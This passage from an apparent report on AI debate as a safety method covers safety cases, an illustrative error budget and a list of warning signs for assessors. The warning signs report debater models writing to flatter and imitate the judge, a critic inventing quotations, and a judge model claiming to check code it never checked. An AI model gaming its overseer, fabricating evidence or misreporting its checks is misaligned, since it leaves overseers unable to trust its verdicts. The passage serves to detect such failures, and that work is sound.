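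Buhl and colleagues propose testing judges in trial debates whose answers are known, though they accept that success may not carry over to questions nobody can check. UK AISI also suggests letting debaters block questions on which they expect people to be biased. That would help with the database only if one of the debaters knew about the error and had a reason to point it out. According to the sketch, current techniques can't yet support a strong argument of this kind.

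*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more generally that AI researchers tend to use safety cases to justify a finished system, while safety-critical industries use them to manage hazards throughout a system's life. For factual claims, the industry approach would mean reopening the case whenever someone withdraws a paper or finds a faulty instrument.

### An error budget

An error budget shows how much each fact adds to the chance of a wrong conclusion. If a conclusion needs ten independent facts and each is 99 percent reliable, the chance that at least one is wrong is

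1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6 percent.

To keep this below 1 percent, each fact has to be about 99.9 percent reliable. Confirming that would require answering about 3,000 test questions without a mistake.

The facts in a real dispute will differ in reliability. A university's decision about free coffee might depend on these, with made-up error rates:

| Facts needed | Chance that each is wrong | Added to the budget |
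|---|---|---|
| Six figures quoted from documents | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Two measurements of caffeine | 1% | 2% |
| One trial result | 5% | 5% |
| One forecast of how many students will take part | 20% | 20% |

The chance of at least one error can't be more than the sum of the error rates, 27.6 percent, however the errors are connected. If the errors are independent, the chance is 26 percent. Halving the error rate for quotes would remove 0.3 percentage points from the sum, while halving it for the forecast would remove 10. The judge should therefore focus on checking the forecast, or choose a plan that doesn't depend on it.

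Errors from a shared source are most dangerous when a conclusion looks safe because many facts support it. Suppose ten facts all come from one database, which has a 1 percent chance of being entirely wrong. Each fact is still 99 percent reliable, but they all fail together. A conclusion that needs all ten facts has a 1 percent chance of failing, compared with 9.6 percent if the facts were independent. But a conclusion that needs only six of the ten also has a 1 percent chance of failing, compared with about one in 41 million if the facts were independent.

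Repeating the debate doesn't remove a shared error. Testers can measure how far the verdicts depend on one source by corrupting that source and counting how many verdicts change.

### Warning signs

An assessor who reads the test results and a sample of the debates should look for the following:

- The judge appears to check things but doesn't. In one of Elasky and colleagues' debates, the critic correctly said that a program failed when n was 0. The judge drew up a table of checks, wrote that the program handled this case separately, and accepted it. The program contained no such instruction.
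- Debaters write to influence the judge instead of answering the question. In the mathematics experiment, the model without a critic learned to insert comments that imitated the judge. It did this in almost every solution by the time training was 60 percent complete, while the judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.
- Debaters invent evidence. When the researchers in that experiment weakened the judge, the critic regularly made up quotations, and the judge was easily swayed.
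- All the judges are copies of one model. In Carro and colleagues' panels of three identical models, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up in 26 percent of cases after discussion. A judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it in only 18 percent. Mixed panels reversed this pattern.
- The developers report one overall accuracy figure, or leave out how often the judge was right when the system was wrong.
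- The people who estimated the error rate used the same judges, documents or instruments as the training did.
- The judge almost never leaves a claim undecided, even when no available observation could settle it.
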